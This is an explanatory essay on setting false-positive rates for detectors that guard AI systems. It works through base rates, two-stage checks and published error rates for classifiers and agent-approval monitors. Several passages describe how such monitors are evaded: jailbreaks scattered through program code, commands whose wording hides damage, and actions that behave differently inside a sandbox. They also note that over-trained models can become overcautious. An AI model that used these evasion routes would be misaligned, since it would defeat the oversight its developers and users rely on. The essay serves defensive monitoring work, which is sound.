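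In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues ask when a defender can recognise an input that triggers a backdoor as the input arrives. In their game, an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. The defender sees the changed function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

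Whether an efficient defence exists depends on how complicated the functions can be. One exists for any kind of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If the functions can be any circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence works in general. This negative result assumes that programmers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from, which is a stronger and less tested assumption than the existence of secure signatures. For decision trees, which classify a case through a series of tests, defence is easier than learning. This suggests that restricting the design can help here, as it does for conservative checkers.

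In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues consider a filter that inspects each prompt to a language model and has less computing power than the model. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for some models an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The model can interpret these prompts because it can do more computation than the filter. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is infeasible.

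They conclude that developers can't make a model safe with external filters alone, and that its own judgement has to be part of the protection. That seems right if the aim is a general guarantee. But the proof shows only that some models have this weakness, and gives no failure rate for the filters that companies use now. The proof also relies on the filter having less computing power than the model, so its argument about prompts doesn't apply to a filter that can do as much computation as the model.

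A weaker filter can still be conservative if it refuses every prompt that it can't fully interpret. It would block the harmful prompts and also every harmless one that it can't distinguish from them. In a customer-service system that receives only simple questions, this might block very few harmless prompts. A general assistant has to handle code, encoded data and long technical documents, so the same policy would block many legitimate requests.

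## Setting a false-positive rate that makes oversight usable

People work around or switch off a detector that blocks too much legitimate work. How many false positives they will accept depends on how often the alarms are right and how much time and effort each alarm takes. When dangerous programs are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-positive rate is low.

### From error rates to precision

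Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it flags 90 dangerous actions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, is therefore 90/100,090, or 0.09%. Someone who investigates 1,000 flagged actions can expect to find about one that is dangerous.

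The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let b be the base rate (the share of all actions that are dangerous), d the share of dangerous actions that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. Then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, b is 0.00001 and d is 0.9. The last column below assumes that one reviewer can investigate 100 alarms a day:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
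|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% | 2 |

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely raises precision. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that caught all 100 would have a precision of 0.10% instead of 0.09%.

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that monitor computers for break-ins. Its example is a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detection system's performance.

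Precision therefore depends on where the detector is used as well as on the detector. On a benchmark in which half the actions are dangerous, the company's detector would have a precision of 99%. A buyer should ask for d and f separately and combine them with several estimates of their own base rate, since any single estimate is often little more than a guess.

The term "false-positive rate" also has two meanings. Here it is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, but people who build bug-finding tools often use it to mean the share of warnings that are wrong. The company's detector has a rate of 1% by the first definition and 99.9% by the second.

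### How errors add up over a long run

A detector that checks every step of a long task has many chances to be wrong. If it flags each harmless step with probability f, and its errors are independent, it flags at least one of n harmless steps with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step, it would interrupt about 18% of harmless 200-step runs. To interrupt fewer than 1% of these runs, it would need a rate of about 0.005% per step.

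In practice, false alarms cluster, because a detector that wrongly flags a particular deployment script will probably flag it every time an agent runs it. The average is still 0.2 false alarms per 200-step run, but they fall on fewer runs. Most users then see hardly any while a few see them constantly, which the average doesn't show.

### What programmers have tolerated

Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it, and programmers have decades of experience with their false alarms. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018), a check that stops code from compiling must never block correct code. The paper allows a check that only posts a comment during code review to have up to 10% "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer takes no positive action.

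This definition depends on what developers do, whether or not the warning is right, so a correct warning counts as a false positive if nobody understands it, and a mistaken one doesn't if it prompts someone to tidy the code. One Google check correctly warned programmers who passed the wrong number of values to a function, but about once a week someone reported the warning as a mistake. The reports stopped when the team reworded the message to explain that the function accepts only one kind of placeholder.

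Sadowski and colleagues say they chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to satisfy developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. Google enforces it by counting clicks on two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful", and disables a check that goes over the limit until its author improves it. In early 2018, users clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times. These counts leave out warnings that nobody clicked on.

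Coverity, which sells a bug-finding tool, described a looser limit in 2010. Its engineers had found that false-positive rates above 30% easily caused problems, and they aimed for rates below 20% in established checks. Customers who had stopped trusting the tool dismissed true warnings as well, especially complicated ones, and then trusted it even less. The first few warnings mattered most, and perhaps three false ones in a row could turn a customer against the tool. These figures come from years of dealing with customers, and nobody tested them in a controlled comparison.

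Other companies count false positives in similar ways. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, weigh missed bugs against reports that nobody acts on. Sonar, which sells a competing tool, reports a false-positive rate of 3.2% for its own product, based on the 137 million issues that users gave feedback on in 2025. Those issues may not be typical of all the issues the tool reports.

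Language models have begun to judge such warnings too. In *CheckerBench* (2026), AI agents write new static-analysis checks, and Claude Opus 5 judges up to ten of the warnings from each check. The check fails if more than 25% of them are false. Ten warnings is a small sample, so a check whose warnings are wrong 40% of the time would still meet this limit in about one case in six, even if the judge made no mistakes.

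OpenAI uses a language model to review code directly. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) reports that programmers there changed their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. By Google's definition, the other 47% or so are effective false positives, almost five times Google's limit. Yet OpenAI made the reviewer a standard part of its work, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. A likely explanation is that dismissing a comment takes little time, while a serious bug can do a lot of damage. OpenAI still chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool.

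These limits don't transfer directly to detectors of dangerous actions. To keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms, the company in the first example would need a detector that flagged only about one harmless action in a million. Counting ignored warnings as false is also risky. If a user ignores a correct warning and an agent wipes the disk, the warning still counts as a false positive.

### Detectors that guard AI systems

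Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for several detectors they run on real traffic. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block conversations that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the original version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successor.

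Other detectors approve or block the actions of coding agents, so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic describes the one in its agent, Claude Code, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in OpenAI's agent, Codex.

| Detector | False positives | Missed cases | Added cost |
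|---|---|---|---|
| Original Constitutional Classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, on a later build | 23.7% more computation |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | At most 0.05% of queries, over a month of production traffic | 1 serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | 3.5% of the later build's overhead |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4%, on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | A few extra tokens per tool call |
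| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of the reviewed actions that users had approved, on OpenAI's internal traffic | 9.7% of synthetic cases of overstepping, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | One model call per reviewed action |

The false-positive figures don't all measure the same thing. The 0.05% is the share of all queries the classifier would have refused, including any correct refusals. It came from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scored real traffic without blocking anything.

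The figure for Codex depends even more on which actions are counted. In a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. Auto-review checks the other 720 and denies 7, which is about 1% of the actions it reviews but 0.07% of all actions. The 0.9% in the table is also based on counting every action that a user approved as harmless, although users sometimes approve dangerous ones.

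#### How far to trust the figures for missed cases

To test the successor classifiers, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Testers found one in about 1,700 hours. Cunningham and colleagues say this is the lowest rate of any version they tested, but a count of one is weak evidence that the successor is better. If it were no better than the earlier build, 198,000 independent attempts would still produce at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time.

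The UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most dangerous questions) on an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Auto mode's classifier missed nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%), so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The sample is small because each case needs a real agent to attempt something dangerous. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

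In an independent test reported in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode did far worse, missing 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocking 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The tasks were deliberately ambiguous and put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates don't describe ordinary work. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, which keeps false positives down but lets through any harm those edits do.

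*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on outside tests that Anthropic has since commissioned. Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of those attacks, but the new version also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic had never seen.

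Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through the web pages and other content they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so this result provides very little evidence about the classifier. The test was more informative about Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

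### What an alarm triggers

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false positive typically means one retry. If each false positive ended the session instead, a 0.4% rate would end 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions, assuming independent errors. Auto mode stops and asks the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one team at the payroll company Gusto found at least one denial, correct or false, in roughly 10% of its sessions and kept using auto mode.

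A detector can also pass a suspicious request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Harmless users still get an answer, so developers can accept more false positives than they could with refusals. But the answer may be worse, and users who aren't told about the switch won't know why. This protects people only if the weaker model can't do the harm in question.

Each time a program asks the user for permission, the user becomes less attentive to the next request. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. To test how carefully people read these prompts, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a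 session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The experiment made the comparison only on dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which method blocks more harmless ones. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have been careless because they had nothing to lose. Real users behave similarly, though. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that approve some commands automatically. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. This suggests that people read a question when the answer is often no, although plans differ from commands in other ways too.

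Halting a training run is among the most expensive responses to an alarm. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million training episodes and stops the run at the first alarm. To keep the chance of a false halt below 10%, the detector could flag at most about one harmless episode in 100 million. Confirming this rate by testing would take about 300 million harmless episodes, 30 times as many as the run contains. It makes more sense for the alarm to alert a person, who decides whether to stop the run.

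A check that only lowers a model's reward during training can be much more sensitive. Trębacz and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable there because the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible. But they warn that a model trained too hard against such a check may become overcautious, and they separately train the reviewer that people see.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

Lowering a detector's flagging threshold catches more dangerous actions but produces more false alarms. Chow's rule, described earlier, is a way to weigh how bad each kind of mistake is in a single case, and the same reasoning works for a whole day's traffic.

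Here is an invented example, again with 10 million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous. A missed action costs $10,000. A false alarm costs $0.10 if it triggers a retry, $5 if a person has to look at it, and $500 if it stops a long job:

| Threshold | Missed | False alarms | Daily cost at $0.10 each | At $5 each | At $500 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 100,000 | $60,000 | $550,000 | $50 million |
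| Medium | 10 | 10,000 | $101,000 | $150,000 | $5.1 million |
| High | 30 | 1,000 | $300,000 | $305,000 | $800,000 |

The low threshold is best for retries, the medium one for human review, and the high one for stopping jobs. The same detector therefore needs a different false-positive rate for each use.

Trębacz and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide whether their code reviewer should post a comment. The expected saving from a correct comment has to exceed the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose missing a real bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does further damage equivalent to losing 10 minutes. If the comment is correct with probability p, the reviewer should post it when 60p is greater than 5 + 10(1 − p), or when p is above about 21%.

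The weak point of such calculations is the estimate of how much harm a missed program would do. A company can measure how long its staff spend on false alarms, but it can only guess at the harm from a disaster that hasn't happened. If it underestimates that harm by a factor of ten, it will set the threshold far too high.

### Working to a review budget

Many organisations set the false-positive rate according to the number of alarms they can investigate. If three reviewers can each handle 100 alarms a day, the company can send them the 300 highest-scoring of a day's 10 million actions. Nearly all of these will be harmless, so the false-positive rate is limited to about 0.003%. This method requires scores that rank actions well, but not accurate probabilities or cost estimates.

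A budget also puts an implicit price on missing a dangerous action. Suppose the 100 lowest-scoring alarms in the daily review include a dangerous action once every ten days, and the reviewer who handles them costs $500 a day. The company then pays about $5,000 for each dangerous action caught among those alarms. If a miss would cost $10,000, the company should hire more reviewers.

A fixed budget works badly when traffic changes. If the number of actions doubles and the staff doesn't, the detector can flag only half the share it flagged before. If an attack produces 1,000 dangerous actions in one day, the reviewers still see only 300 actions. So the company needs a separate rule for days when unusually many actions score highly, such as blocking them until someone can review them.

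Another way to save reviewers' time is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies policies that wait before responding, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the system useless. Suppose one agent in 100,000 is dangerous, and each check flags 90% of dangerous agents and 1% of harmless ones. After one alarm, the chance that an agent is dangerous is 0.09%. After two independent alarms it is 7%, and after three it is 88%. Waiting is reasonable if the agent's early actions are reversible, but it doesn't help if the first action wipes the disk.

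### Two-stage detectors

A two-stage detector runs a first check, which uses few resources, on every program, and a second, more resource-intensive check only on the programs the first one flags. In the simplest design, it raises an alarm only if both checks flag the program. The first check can then have a high false-positive rate, because its false positives lead only to a second check.

In auto mode, a language model first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. It is told to block when in doubt, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The same model then reasons about the flagged actions, which clears about 95% of the false alarms and reduces the false-positive rate to 0.4%. But this second check also clears some dangerous actions, which raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

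Checking traffic in two stages can save a lot of compute. In the intermediate version of the Constitutional Classifiers, the first check uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. Together they use 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the second check on everything. The successor's first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

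#### When both checks make the same mistakes

Suppose two checks each flag 1% of harmless actions, and an action raises an alarm only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, only 0.01% of harmless actions raise an alarm. But if the second check also flags half of the first one's false alarms, 0.5% do, which is 50 times as many. Running the second check then takes extra resources and removes only half the false alarms.

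Some systems raise an alarm if either of two checks flags an action, so they miss only the dangerous actions that both checks miss. If each check misses 10% of dangerous actions independently, the system misses 1%, but if the second check misses 60% of the ones the first misses, the system misses 6%. Shared misses don't harm a system that requires both checks to flag an action, since it already misses everything that either check misses.

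Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different checks gave to about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Two separate language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the larger one. Averaging the two classifiers' scores reduced successful attacks only modestly, while averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's reduced them a lot. The successor system therefore combines the probe's and the classifier's scores for every conversation the probe sends to the classifier, so the classifier's score alone doesn't decide the outcome.

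Checks that look at different things can still miss the same attacks. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. Attackers scattered a dangerous question through the functions of a computer program and asked for the answer in disguised form, so neither text looked dangerous by itself. A single classifier that reads the message and the answer together roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks. Attackers look for inputs that every check misses, so independent errors on ordinary traffic don't guarantee independent errors under attack.

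The two stages of auto mode read the same text, so more reasoning can't reveal anything that isn't in it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two harmful commands that auto mode allowed. In one case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrote part of the source code. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Both commands matched the user's request, and nothing in their wording revealed the damage.

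The method in *Shall We Approve?* runs each command in a sandbox first and gives the approver a short report of what changed. With this report, the approver blocked both commands. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. A command that behaves differently in the sandbox, or waits until the test is over, would still get through.

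### Showing that the rate is low

Showing with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, by the rule of three from the discussion of sampling. Many published tests are much smaller. *Parallax* (2026) reports a 0% false-positive rate for a system that guards AI agents, based on 50 legitimate actions. That result is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, which would interrupt nearly every long task.

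In its strictest setting, the same system wrongly blocked 18 of the 50 actions. Fourteen of these false positives came from a classifier that was trained to recognise malicious text but was applied to actions such as writing a file or sending an email.

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates that no false positives in 10,000 samples puts an upper limit of 0.038% on the false-positive rate. This is slightly above the 0.03% from the rule of three because the calculation also allows for a lower limit. But the test used samples generated from templates, which may not resemble real use. The test itself also caused a high false-positive rate in one component, which watches for suspicious patterns of behaviour. That component flags anyone who sends 60 or more requests a minute, and the test program was sending about 250 a second.

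Real traffic is a better source of harmless cases, and a plentiful one. When only 100 of 10 million actions are dangerous, a developer can run the detector without letting it block anything and count every flag as a false positive, without labelling the actions first. This overstates the false-positive rate by at most 0.001 percentage points. If there are few enough flags, people can investigate them and correct the count. The developer can't measure the miss rate this way, because any dangerous actions the detector missed are unlabelled among the millions it didn't flag.
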